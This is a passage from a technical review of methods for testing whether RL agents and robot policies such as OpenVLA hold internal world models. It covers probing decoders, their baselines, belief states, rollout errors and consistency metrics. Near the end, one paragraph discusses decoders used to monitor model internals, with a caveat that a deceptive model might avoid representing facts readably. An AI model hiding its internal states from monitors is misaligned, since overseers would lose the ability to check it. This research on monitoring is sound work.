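| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Linear decoders produced all 16 of these scores, mostly from layers 7 and 15, and all of them also beat the embedding baseline. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, and that the decoders did not simply learn the transitions themselves.

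It may seem odd that the distant future is easier to predict than the next step. Molinari and colleagues attribute this to noise, which dominates the change over one step and matters less over thirty. The choice of target probably contributes too. Let ρ be the correlation between one number in the embedding now and the same number K steps later, and suppose its variance stays constant. The best linear prediction of the change, using only the current value, has

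R² = (1 − ρ) / 2.

An unusually high or low value will probably move back toward the average, so the current value helps predict the change. The score is 0.01 when ρ = 0.98 and rises to 0.5 as ρ falls to zero. Much of the increase in the table could therefore occur without any knowledge of robots, so the evidence for a world model has to come from the lead over the embedding baseline.

### Other explanations for the lead

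The paper counts OpenVLA's imitation training as a special case of policy-based reinforcement learning. But this training involved no reward, so the result can't show that learning from reward produces a world model. Repeating the experiment on the same network before and after reinforcement learning would test that claim.

The more serious problem is that OpenVLA outputs the arm's next movement, and moving the arm changes the image. Its activations may improve the prediction simply because they contain the intended action. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted linear decoders to the averaged activations of OpenVLA and three other robot-control models. The decoders could partly recover the action before OpenVLA had generated any of it, though less accurately than they recovered the arm's current position.

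Image changes and actions are also linked in LIBERO. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Future for Action*, used three frozen image encoders that were not part of any robot policy. Linear decoders predicted the next 32 actions from the current image with an R-squared of 0.27 to 0.43. Adding the observed changes in the encoders' features at two later times raised this to between 0.35 and 0.58. If the changes help identify the actions, the actions should also help predict the changes, so giving Molinari and colleagues' baseline the actions would probably raise its score.

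*AdaPolicy* (2026) trains a robot policy to predict its next block of actions as well as its current one. This made the future position of the target object easier to decode, even though training used no future observations as targets. The paper treats this as a sign that the policy's representation moves forward in time. We would also expect this result if the decoder were using information about where the arm was going to push or carry the object.

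One of Molinari and colleagues' results counts somewhat against this explanation. Versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO had a smaller lead over the embedding baseline than the original model. Fine-tuning should have brought the intended actions closer to those in the episodes, so one might expect a larger lead if intentions fully explained it. An early checkpoint of OpenVLA did worse still, with the embeddings sometimes beating its activations. Pretraining evidently added something useful, but that could have been better vision.

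The baseline may have lacked other information too. The image embedding doesn't contain the written instruction, which can determine what the robot does in a given scene. The activations contain it if the researchers averaged them over all positions, but not if they averaged over the image positions alone, because OpenVLA processes the image before the words and each position receives information only from earlier ones. Giving the baseline the instruction would remove this uncertainty.

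Averaging could also put the baseline at a disadvantage, because an average over image patches loses much of the information about where things are. By layer 7, the network has combined information from different patches, so averaging there may preserve more of the layout. The baseline should receive the separate patches or the true positions of the arm and objects.

The uneven choice of decoders, noted in the previous section, also favoured the activations. Each entry in the table is the best of up to 16 candidates (four layers, two kinds of decoder, and activations with or without the embedding), while the baseline had two. In 12 of the 16 entries, the best decoder received both the activations and the embedding. As in conditional probing, a fair comparison for those entries would use an equally well-tuned decoder that receives the embedding and a placeholder instead of the activations.

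The shuffled-label tests don't show whether the activations encode the environment's dynamics, because activations that contained only the intended action could pass them too. A more demanding test would compare the activations with a baseline that has the embedding, the instruction and the action, then repeat the comparison on forced actions. The published results are good evidence that OpenVLA's activations help predict what happens when the robot behaves as usual, but weak evidence that they encode the dynamics.

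### Forcing other actions on a robot

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, came much closer to the test that the OpenVLA study needed. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a version that outputs eight actions at a time, on a task in which a robot puts two mugs on two plates. At each of 404 moments, they ran 32 different action sequences in the simulator and recorded where the mugs ended up. The target was a physical position instead of an embedding, and each internal state was paired with many different outcomes.

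A decoder given only the activations predicted the mugs' current heights in held-out episodes accurately (scores of 0.96 and 0.97) but their heights after the actions poorly (0.64 and 0.62). Adding the action sequence to the decoder's input raised the scores for the later heights to 0.95 and 0.96.

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could make an action's effect depend on the situation. Let z be the activations and u a numerical summary of the action sequence. They compared

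Δ = w·z + v·u and Δ = zᵀWu,

where Δ is the predicted change in position and w, v and W are learned weights. In the first formula, an action has the same effect in every situation. In the second, its effect depends on z. This matters because raising the arm lifts a mug only if the gripper is holding it. The first kind of decoder scored 0.80 to 0.95 on the changes in the mugs' positions and the second 0.90 to 0.98.

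The second decoder's success can't come from the robot's habits, because the actions were forced and the decoder had to predict different outcomes for different actions from the same moment. Jeong and colleagues infer that the activations encode what an action will do to the objects. But the activations might encode only that the gripper is holding the mug, and the decoder might have learned for itself that held mugs rise with the arm. One could test this by giving the same decoder the true positions of the arm, gripper and mugs in place of the activations.

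### Predicting the agent without predicting the environment

If a decoder can succeed by predicting what the agent will do, it helps to measure separately how well it makes those predictions. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did this for four agents that play Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned world model. DRC has no such model but behaves as if it plans, for instance by improving when it has more time to compute. IMPALA is an ordinary model-free agent that shows no signs of planning.

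The researchers trained neural networks to predict each agent's next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. They also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game or the reward, and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The baseline received the current state and action, so the agent's internals had to add predictive information beyond those two inputs.

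With 50,000 training examples, adding MuZero's plan raised action-prediction accuracy from 40% to 87%. The plans of both explicit planners, MuZero and Thinker, also greatly improved predictions about the blue square. The hidden activations of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved predictions of actions but not of the blue-square event. (Bush and colleagues likewise found that decoders for their Sokoban agent's future actions only slightly beat the observation baseline.) Chung and colleagues suggest that DRC and IMPALA ignored the blue square because it didn't affect their reward. MuZero and Thinker used a world model trained to reproduce the whole image, including the blue square.

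The researchers also simulated DRC and IMPALA in a separately trained world model and used the simulated future as a clue, instead of reading the agents' plans. With an accurate model, this worked even better than reading the explicit planners' plans. They then made the world models worse in three separate tests, using a much smaller model, an environment that randomly cancelled 25% of the agent's actions, and one that displayed the character in slightly the wrong place. The two kinds of prediction again gave different results. The simulations generally lost more accuracy than the plans when predicting actions, while the results for the blue square were mixed. A plan can reveal what the agent is about to do even if the agent is wrong about what will happen.

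Whether the agent reaches the blue square depends mostly on the route it chooses, so predicting this is still an imperfect test of what the agent knows about the environment. A better test in Sokoban would be to force the agent to make five moves it had not chosen and have the decoder predict where the boxes end up.

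## Testing for what the current observation does not show

If the target is hidden from the current observation, as a ball's direction is when only its position is visible, a decoder that reliably recovers it from an agent's internal states must be using information the network kept from earlier steps. Testing for hidden targets is the strongest way to address the problem that any network, trained or not, can pass its current input on to the decoder. It does not solve the problem completely, because an untrained network can also pass on some of its earlier inputs, which the decoder can then combine by itself.

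### Belief states

An agent that sees only part of the environment can at best know how probable each environment state is. Its belief state is the set of these probabilities, given everything it has observed and done so far. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) explains that an agent needs nothing from its history beyond the belief state to act optimally.

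Updating a belief state doesn't require going back over the whole history. Suppose b(s) is the current probability of state s, and the agent takes action a and then observes o′. The new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o′|s′) Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s) / Z,

where O(o′|s′) is the probability of observing o′ in state s′, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The sum uses the dynamics to carry the old belief forward by one step. Multiplying by O then rules out the states that don't fit the new observation.

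If the agent first sees the ball in cell 4, it should assign probability one half to each of (4, right) and (4, left). If the ball then rolls, these states become (5, right) and (3, left), and seeing the ball in cell 5 rules out (3, left). If the agent holds the ball instead, it sees cell 4 again, and both probabilities should stay at one half.

If an agent's internal state matched the belief state at every step, the agent would be applying the environment's dynamics, at least for the actions it takes. But a successful decoder doesn't prove that the agent does this, because the decoder itself may be computing the updates.

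### One frame or two

Suppose the ball always rolls and the agent sees only which cell the ball is in. In cells 0 and 9, the next move is certain. In the eight cells between them, the ball is equally likely to be going either way, so the best guess is right half the time. Over the 18 states of a full cycle, a decoder that receives one frame predicts the next move correctly at most 2 + 8 = 10 times, or 56%. A decoder that also receives the previous frame can always be right, because the two cells show the direction.

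A decoder on the internal states that is right clearly more often than 10 times in 18 therefore shows that the agent has memory, but not that it has learned the dynamics. There are only 18 possible pairs of successive cells, so if the network merely stored the last two frames, the decoder could learn a table of 18 rows, just as it could when the direction was visible. The history baseline is also perfect here, so the decoder on the internal states can't beat it.

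The test is harder if the agent holds the ball still on a random half of the steps and the decoder has to predict which cell the ball will enter when it next rolls. If the ball stayed still in every frame the decoder receives, those frames contain no more information than a single frame.

| Frames the decoder receives | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% |
| 2 | 77.8% |
| 3 | 88.9% |
| 5 | 97.2% |

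If a network keeps track of the direction, a decoder can make perfect predictions from its internal states however long the agent has held the ball. If the decoder is still right after ten holds in a row, the network must be doing more than storing the last few frames. But the network might store only the last cell that differed from the present one, with the decoder working out the direction from the two cells.

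### Information about the belief state

Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information agents retain about the belief state as they learn. They trained several kinds of recurrent network to estimate the value of each action. In one task, the agent's first observation reveals which of two turns at the end of a 50-cell corridor leads to a treasure, and the agent has to remember this until it reaches the end.

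The mutual information between the internal state and the belief state rose during training, reaching about 6.5 bits of a possible 6.67 in the best cases. No network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Some of the rise could have come from changes in behaviour, since an agent that learns to walk down the corridor visits more positions and so has more to keep track of. But Lambrechts and colleagues also found a rise when they measured the same networks on histories where some or all of the actions were random.

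They then gave the environment extra variables that drifted at random and did not affect reward. During training, the networks' information about these variables fell while their information about the relevant ones rose. The networks must therefore have carried information about the irrelevant variables before learning which variables mattered, so the untrained-network baseline is still necessary when the target is hidden.

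### How much an untrained network remembers

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) ran this baseline on networks that learned to predict reward in tasks taken from experiments on mice. A smell signals that a reward will arrive between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later, and in one version 10% of the rewards never arrive. The network observes nothing between the smell and the reward, so it can tell whether a reward is still likely only by keeping track of time. Its actions have no effect, so the tasks test reward prediction but not control.

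The networks had 50 units and learned only to estimate value. After training, a linear decoder recovered the 25-component belief state with an R-squared of 0.61 in the version where reward always came and 0.67 in the version where it sometimes did not. Training improved the decoding, but the scores beforehand were already 0.38 and 0.41, about three-fifths of the final values.

Untrained networks can do better than that. Their scores rose with the number of units and depended on the scale of the random weights, which controls how long a network keeps responding to an input. With suitable weights, a linear readout from an untrained network estimated value almost as well as a trained network did, and the belief state was decodable too. An untrained baseline can therefore be too weak if researchers try only one network size and one weight scale.

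A test without a decoder distinguished trained from untrained networks more reliably. Hennig and colleagues let each network's activity settle, gave the network a single smell or reward, and counted the steps until the activity returned to where it had settled. In the version with missing rewards, the belief state should return 14 steps after a smell, when the last possible reward time has passed, and 10 steps after a reward, the shortest gap before another smell. Every trained network took longer to return after a smell than after a reward, as the belief state does, and the untrained networks didn't show this pattern. The test measures how the internal state changes by itself, and a decoder can't produce those changes.

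### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The blind navigation agents trained by Wijmans and colleagues are a more demanding case, because the hidden information is the layout of a whole house. Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the agents' memory reached by limiting it to the most recent steps. Success was close to zero with a memory of one step and kept improving until the limit reached about 1,000 steps, over which the agents travelled 89 metres on average.

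The researchers then trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory at the end of its journey. The decoder had to mark each spot within 2.5 metres of the agent's path as free or blocked. They tested it on 5,000 journeys through houses that neither the agent nor the decoder had encountered. For the baseline, they moved an untrained agent along the trained agent's path, so that both received the same history.

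The decoded maps overlapped with the true ones by 32.5% on average for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones (the overlap is the intersection of the two maps divided by their union). This is good evidence that training made the layout easier to recover, but how much of the map was in the agent's memory is less clear. When an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that predicting unvisited places also requires knowledge of how houses are usually laid out, and the decoder could have learned this from its own training data. They report no history baseline, which here would be a decoder that draws the map from the full list of the agent's positions. Comparing the two decoders would show whether the agent's memory contains more than a good record of its path.

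They also decoded the agent's earlier positions. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given an internal state from a different journey. That baseline is rather weak, because the agent's current observation includes its position relative to the start. A decoder could make a reasonable guess by picking a point back towards the start, without any memory of the route. An input baseline would measure how much this contributes.

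The errors were larger for detours where the agent went out and came back. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agents forget detours and keep what is relevant to reaching the goal. This is plausible, and a network that only stored its history would not be expected to forget detours. But a decoder that estimated the route from just the start and current positions would also miss them, so this result also needs an input baseline.

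The memory transplant described in the first section is harder to explain away. A second agent that started with a trained agent's final memory had a path efficiency of 85%, where 100% means the shortest possible path, compared with 63% for the first agent. The second agent was itself a kind of decoder, because it had learned to use the memories it was given. But an untrained network's memory of the same journey helped it no more than an empty memory, and with either one it did about 13 percentage points worse than with the trained agent's memory.

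The map result did not clearly extend to agents that could see. For agents with a depth camera, the overlap was 40.1% when trained and 42.9% when untrained. The trained agent did better, 61.8% to 53.1%, on another measure that gives free and blocked space equal weight. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that vision lets an agent navigate with simpler strategies, so it has less need to remember a map.

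### What agents remember without being asked

An agent may also observe something its task gives it no reason to remember. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) trained agents to explore a room full of objects by rewarding them for each object they visited. At the end of an episode, a decoder received the agent's internal state and a question such as "What shape is the red object?" The object was usually no longer in view, so the agent had to remember it. Gradients from the decoder could not reach the agent.

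One agent learned from reward alone. Two others, SimCore and CPC|A, also learned to predict what they would see after their next several actions. SimCore had to generate the future images, while CPC|A only had to distinguish the real future image from images taken from other episodes. Two more agents served as comparisons, one trained on blank images and the other directly on the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to four kinds of question.

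| Agent | Shape of an object | Colour of an object | Number of objects of one colour | Colour of an object near another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank images | 4 | 10 | 24 | 9 |
| Reward only | 4 | 10 | 38 | 9 |
| CPC\|A | 6 | 8 | 39 | 10 |
| SimCore | 72 | 81 | 57 | 59 |
| Trained to answer | 96 | 81 | 57 | 72 |

The reward-only agent explored well and visited every object more than once, but its internal state was no more useful for naming shapes and colours than that of an agent that had seen nothing. Deeper decoders, up to 12 layers, improved SimCore's results but never recovered the answers from the reward-only agent, so a weak decoder doesn't explain the failure. The success of the agent trained to answer also shows that the images contained the necessary information and that the task was learnable.

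SimCore's success therefore came from its extra training, not from the reward. But learning to predict was not enough, since CPC|A did little better than the reward-only agent. This may be because CPC|A could identify the right image from a few cues, whereas SimCore had to reproduce the objects. Das and colleagues got the same ranking in a second simulated environment. They also tested SimCore on combinations of colour and shape held out of the decoder's training data. The decoder still did far better than chance, so it can't have simply memorised which shape went with which colour.

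### Agents trained to track their position

Extra training also matters in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025). Its environment, ForageWorld, is a 96 by 96 grid in which an agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it, and every episode has a new layout. Its observations do not include its position relative to where it started, so it has to work this out from its own movements.

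Simmons-Edler and colleagues used a linear decoder to recover an agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, but they had also trained the agent to output its current position. When they removed that objective and trained with reward alone, the decoder did no better than chance. They infer that the network can't encode its position without the extra objective, but a linear decoder's failure doesn't establish this. The agents trained without the objective moved around in much the same way, although they performed worse in large arenas, so they may have encoded position in another format or relied on local cues.

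The predictions of future positions have attracted more attention. In a later summary, also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call them a strong indicator of planning and stress that the agent's training included no planning objective. But if the agent's internal state encodes its current position, that is already a good clue to where it will be. The researchers compared the decoder with a baseline based on how far the agent moves on average. Even if this baseline is as strict as assuming that the agent stays put, a decoder could beat it without using any information about a plan.

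As with OpenVLA's image embeddings, the current value alone helps to predict the change. Here the value is the agent's position. An agent near the edge will probably move back towards the middle, and these agents often returned to where they started. A decoder given the agent's true position would be a better baseline for the claim about planning.

The researchers also trained the decoder on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the rest, so the test included no new arenas. Since the agent chose its own actions, a good prediction could reflect the agent's intentions rather than the dynamics of ForageWorld.

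A small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 is consistent with the study by Das and colleagues. It trained small transformers on sequences of moves through a grid, without any reward. The models received only their own moves and the pattern of nearby walls, so they had to infer their position from the history. A linear decoder identified the exact position with about 0.71 accuracy in an ordinary model, trained to predict only the next item, and about 0.95 in models trained to predict further ahead. A nonlinear decoder couldn't recover the missing information from the ordinary model, and making the models four times larger widened the accuracy gap between the two kinds of model.

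The author's first few attempts showed no difference between the models, because the target was visible in the current input and every model scored almost perfectly. Someone who tested only visible targets could have concluded that the training objective makes no difference. The author suggests that developers could train models to have internal states that are easier to monitor. A decoder might then detect, for example, that a user has withdrawn permission for an action earlier in a conversation. So far this is only a proposal. The grid experiment doesn't show that it would work for permissions, and the author cautions that the experiment provides no evidence about deception, where a model may have an incentive not to represent the relevant fact in a readable way.

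### Withholding observations

An agent could, at least in principle, recover all these targets by remembering what happened. A stricter test is to let the environment change while the agent can't see it. The agent then needs to know some of the dynamics to work out the present state.

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, withheld observations from the agent at random steps during training. At those steps, a separate network generated a substitute from the previous observation, real or generated, and the agent's last action. They trained this network and the policy together on reward alone, with no objective for accurate prediction, so the network improved only in ways that helped the agent.

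In one task, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. Agents could do this when they saw only 10% of the observations, and they succeeded about half the time when they saw 5%. In a car-racing game, they could still drive around the track with 70% of the observations missing. The observations substituted for the missing ones followed the car's small movements relative to the road and sometimes showed a bend in advance, although they occasionally showed one that wasn't there.

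Since the substitutes have the same format as real observations, researchers can compare the two without training a decoder, which might itself learn the dynamics. Freeman and colleagues also tested the gap-filling network by training new policies entirely on its output and then using them in the real task. Some could swing the real pole up and balance it briefly. The best results came from networks trained with only about 3–5% of the observations. With many more, the agent didn't need the gap-filling network, so the network never learned the dynamics.

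These networks often learned only part of the environment's dynamics. In a grid where the agent collected apples and avoided fires, a typical network reliably predicted the next observation only when the agent moved down or right, which was enough for the task. Another kind of network produced substitutes that had no recognisable relation to the real observations, yet its agents scored almost as well, presumably because the policy had learned to use the information they encoded. Accurate predictions are therefore good evidence of learned dynamics, but a network that doesn't produce them may still have learned something useful.

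The design also gave the agent a dedicated place for a model, which ordinary model-free agents lack. To test those agents, researchers could combine missing observations with decoder reuse. In the ball example, they would train a decoder for the ball's cell only on steps when the agent can see the ball, then hide the ball for several steps and apply the decoder unchanged. The decoder has learned only to read the cell that the agent currently sees, so it can't supply the ball's later movements. If its output moves along the row and turns back at cell 9 while the ball is hidden, the agent's network must be producing that motion.

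## What a low validation error leaves out

A decoder that predicts the next environment state from an agent's internal state and an action may have a low validation error under every control described so far, but that error is an average over single-step predictions in the states the researchers recorded. A world model also has to predict accurately for rare events, over several steps and in unfamiliar states. Much of the evidence on these points comes from systems with an explicit world model, because researchers can compare that model's predictions with what happens.

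### Rare events

If doors open in 1% of steps, a decoder that is wrong about every opening can still be 99% accurate. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) shows how much damage such an error can do in a grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. A planner predicts the results of possible moves with a world model and picks the best ones.

One of the models learned from 12,000 random steps, which rarely included picking up the key. On variables that range from 0 to 1, its mean squared error was at most 0.006 for positions and 0.070 for whether the agent was carrying the key. But at the moment of pickup, when the correct value for carrying was 1, the model predicted 0.19. The door opened only for values above 0.5, so the goal was unreachable in the model. The planner never succeeded with this model, although it succeeded 97% of the time with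 other models that had the same total error.

Wang and colleagues also built models from the true rules and added noise to chosen variables. Two of these models had nearly equal total errors, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had noise only on irrelevant variables, such as the position of a distractor, and the planner succeeded 97% of the time. The second had most of its noise on relevant variables, and success fell to 37%.

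Counting only the errors on relevant variables predicted success well for the models with added noise, but not for the models trained on data. For the models with added noise, the rank correlation between this error and success was −0.98, compared with −0.32 for total error. Among the trained models, the one with the lowest error on relevant variables succeeded in only 4% of episodes, because its predictions drifted away from anything it had seen in training. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the error at critical events separately. For a decoder, this means reporting its accuracy on door openings alongside its overall accuracy.

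### The effect of the action

An average can also hide whether the prediction depends on the action. Suppose someone holds the toy ball on a random half of its steps, and a decoder always predicts that it will move half a cell. From (4, right), the prediction is 4.5 whether the ball rolls to 5 or stays at 4. The decoder ignores the action, but its R-squared for the next position is 0.96, better than the persistence baseline's 0.93. A second decoder always predicts a position one cell too far to the right. Its R-squared is only 0.86, but it correctly predicts how much the next position differs between holding the ball and letting it roll.

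Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separate these two kinds of error. They return a simulator to the same starting state, try K different action sequences, and compare the model's predicted encoding pⱼ for each sequence with the encoding zⱼ of what really happened. With p̄ and z̄ as the averages over all K sequences,

(1/K) Σⱼ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σⱼ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖².

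The first term on the right is the error common to all the sequences, and the second is the error in the differences between them. The first toy decoder has error only in the differences, and the second has only the common error.

Min and colleagues tested four world models on four tasks. The common error was larger than the error in the differences in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking of action sequences more than correcting only the common error, even though it left a larger total error. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, correcting the common error helped more on two tasks, so neither kind of error is always more important. Reporting the two errors separately would at least show whether a low total error depends on the model getting the effects of actions right.

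### The noise floor

If the environment is partly random, even a perfect decoder makes errors. Let m be the average of the target y given everything the decoder receives. The mean squared error of its prediction ŷ is then

E[(y − ŷ)²] = E[(ŷ − m)²] + E[Var(y | input)].

Training can reduce the first term to zero but can't change the second. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) relies on this fact. It rewards agents for visiting places where their world model is improving, and the expected improvement from more training on purely random transitions is zero.

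Suppose gusts of wind stop the toy ball on a random half of its steps, and the decoder's input doesn't show which ones. The best prediction under squared error is a move of half a cell, and the mean squared error can't fall below 0.25. The highest possible R-squared for the change in position is then 0.5, which would be a poor score if the input showed when the ball would stop.

In a simulator, researchers can estimate the floor, the lowest achievable error, by returning to the same state, repeating the same action many times and measuring how much the outcomes vary. The floor is higher if the agent's internal state lacks information about the environment state, because the decoder then also has to average over the states the environment could be in. Without an estimate of the floor, it is hard to tell whether a mediocre score reflects a poor representation or an unpredictable environment.

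### Errors that grow

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so an early error affects everything after it. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a standard bound. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and the model can multiply an existing error by at most L. The error after K steps is then at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴷ − 1) / (L − 1).

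With an error of 0.01 per step and a growth factor of 1.1, the bound on the accumulated error after 30 steps is 0.01 × (1.1³⁰ − 1) / 0.1, or about 1.64. With the same error per step, the bound would be 0.30 if errors only added up, and it would never exceed 0.10 if the growth factor were 0.9, because earlier errors would shrink by 10% at each step. These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel.

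In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict a planet's next position, then had it generate 50 positions in a row. The first errors were small, but they grew, and the predicted planet often fell into its sun or flew off to infinity. Adding noise to the earlier positions during training made the rollouts much more stable, presumably because the model learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs.

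Planning over long distances can fail even when single-step predictions improve. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel on Two-Room. The goals were positions from recorded journeys, 25 or 100 frames after the start, and the planner had 50 steps to reach them. In the table, a single-step error of 1 is no better than assuming that nothing moves.

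| Version | Single-step error | Reached goals 25 frames away | Reached goals 100 frames away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% |
| Published weights | 0.410 | 84% | 12% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% |

The versions with better single-step predictions did better on the nearer goals, but the least accurate version was by far the best on the distant ones. There, the other two often overshot and finished farther from the goal, on average, than an agent acting at random. The cause is unclear, because the least accurate version also received one frame at a time instead of three, and Singh trained each version only once. Still, the comparison shows that single-step error can be a bad way to choose a model for long-range planning.

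### States outside the data

A validation set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a low error on it doesn't show that the error will be low on unfamiliar states. To save time, Singh first tested planning in a simplified copy of Two-Room that looked almost the same to a person. The planner did worse than random actions there, but a linear decoder for the agent's position still scored about 0.99 because he was testing it on frames from the original environment.

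The problem was visible in the encodings, where frames from the copy were typically 61 units from the nearest real frame, while real frames were about 2.4 units from their nearest neighbours. This check takes little computation, and researchers could run it before applying a decoder to any new set of internal states. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for comparing world models, likewise finds that mild visual changes sharply reduce planning success for most of the models it tests.

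A decoder with a low validation error can still misread a rollout, even in a familiar environment. Researchers normally train and test a decoder on encodings of real observations, but a rollout consists of encodings that the model has predicted. *Where World Models Break* (2026) acknowledges that a decoder's accuracy on encodings of real observations doesn't guarantee its accuracy on predicted encodings. If the decoded rollout is wrong, the model, the decoder or both may be at fault. Comparing the predicted encodings directly with encodings of what really happened avoids the need for a decoder.

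### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider build their definition of a faithful world model around this comparison. Let f be the environment's true dynamics, so that action a turns state s into f(s, a). Let r(s) be the encoding the model produces when the environment is in state s, and let f̂ be the model's own rule for predicting the next encoding. The model is faithful if it meets two conditions:

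1. f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action. Predicting the result of an action from the current encoding gives the same answer as taking the action and encoding what happens.
2. Different states always have different encodings.

The toy ball shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose a model encodes only whether the ball's cell is even or odd. Rolling always switches between even and odd, and holding never does, so the model can predict its next encoding perfectly. It meets the first condition but fails the second, since it can't distinguish cell 4 from cell 6. Another model might meet the second condition by encoding all 18 states separately, but fail the first because it predicts that the ball keeps rolling when someone holds it.

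Something close to the even-or-odd model can occur in practice. Min and colleagues report that when LeWorldModel was trained without the term that keeps its encodings spread out, its prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, because nearly identical encodings are easy to predict, but planning success fell on every task. A decoder can detect this kind of failure. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, removing the same term gave a state score of −6.14 and a success rate of 2%.

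To test the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduce latent rollout consistency, or LRC. The model encodes the start of an episode, receives the recorded actions and predicts H steps ahead without seeing any further observations. Its predicted encoding ẑ is then compared with the encoding z of what really happened:

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H).

They calculate R-squared across episodes for each number in the encoding, then average these scores, giving more weight to numbers that vary more. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. The even-or-odd model would too, so they also use decoders to check how much of the environment state the encoding contains. *world2vec* (2026) has since adopted LRC and also directly compares the learned dynamics with the true ones.

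LRC requires a model that predicts its own next encoding. A model-free agent has no such component, so researchers can't calculate LRC for it without training a separate predictor, and that predictor might learn the dynamics itself. The closest equivalent for these agents is the hidden-ball test at the end of the previous section.

### Perfect decoding with corrupted transitions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed a serious fault to show that decoding can miss one. The task was the version of CartPole in which the pole starts hanging down. The planner used the real simulator instead of a learned model, and they added random noise to each predicted transition. The planner compared 50 possible action sequences, took the first action of the best one, and planned again.

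The encoding in this case was the environment state itself, so decoding was perfect at every noise level. But as the noise increased, the planner's predictions got worse and its reward fell, as did LRC. Decoding the next state would not have revealed the fault either, since the decoder could have learned the real transitions from its own training data.

A second case added an invertible nonlinear transformation of the state. A linear decoder did poorly even with no noise, while a nonlinear one remained perfect at every noise level. The linear decoder's score therefore reflected the harmless change of format, not the fault in the transitions.

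A third case kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder. LRC could then fall sharply while the decoding score and the reward both stayed high. Small errors in the starting encoding grew over the 30-step rollout, but the planner started again from a new observation after every action, which probably limited their effect on the reward. A low LRC is therefore a sign that the long-range predictions are wrong, but the agent may still perform well.

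### Three world models on simple tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a pole upright by turning its pivot) and Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target). DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn from reward, while LeWorldModel learns only to predict, and a planner uses it afterwards. For each task, they trained versions on the true environment state and versions on images, with four runs of each.

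The test data came from 1,000 episodes of varied random actions, so the agents' habits couldn't explain the predictions. The low decoding errors reported earlier (mostly 0–7% of the shuffled control's for positions and 3–22% for velocities) didn't guarantee good rollouts. Rollouts from images deteriorated faster than rollouts from the true state and came close to the persistence baseline. Errors were also larger at high speeds, which an overall average doesn't show.

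The table shows results for CartPole. Some versions of the model received the true velocities along with the images, but only while encoding real observations, so they still had to predict how the velocities would change.

| World model and input | LRC at 10 steps | Velocity decoding error |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3, images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
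| TD-MPC2, images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2, images and velocities | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWorldModel, true state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWorldModel, images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| LeWorldModel, images and velocities | 99.6% | 1.3% |

With images, all three models have velocity errors of around 10%, but their LRC ranges from 30% to 97%, so the decoding error doesn't determine how well a model predicts.

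Across the three tasks, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards with a very low LRC. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that these agents found task-specific shortcuts, or that their policy and value networks made up for the faulty predictions. LeWorldModel had no policy or value network. On CartPole, it earned a reward of 757 when it received the true state but only 151 when it received images, despite an LRC of 97% at 10 steps. Swinging the pole up takes much longer than 10 steps, so accurate short rollouts were not enough.

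LRC scores are also hard to compare between models, because each model is scored on its own encoding. LeWorldModel still had an LRC of 79% when it received one image at a time, even though decoders could no longer recover the velocities. Its encoding may mostly represent things that change little in 10 steps. Scoring an unchanged copy of the starting encoding as the prediction would show how much of the 79% required any prediction.

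### Velocity and nonlinear observations

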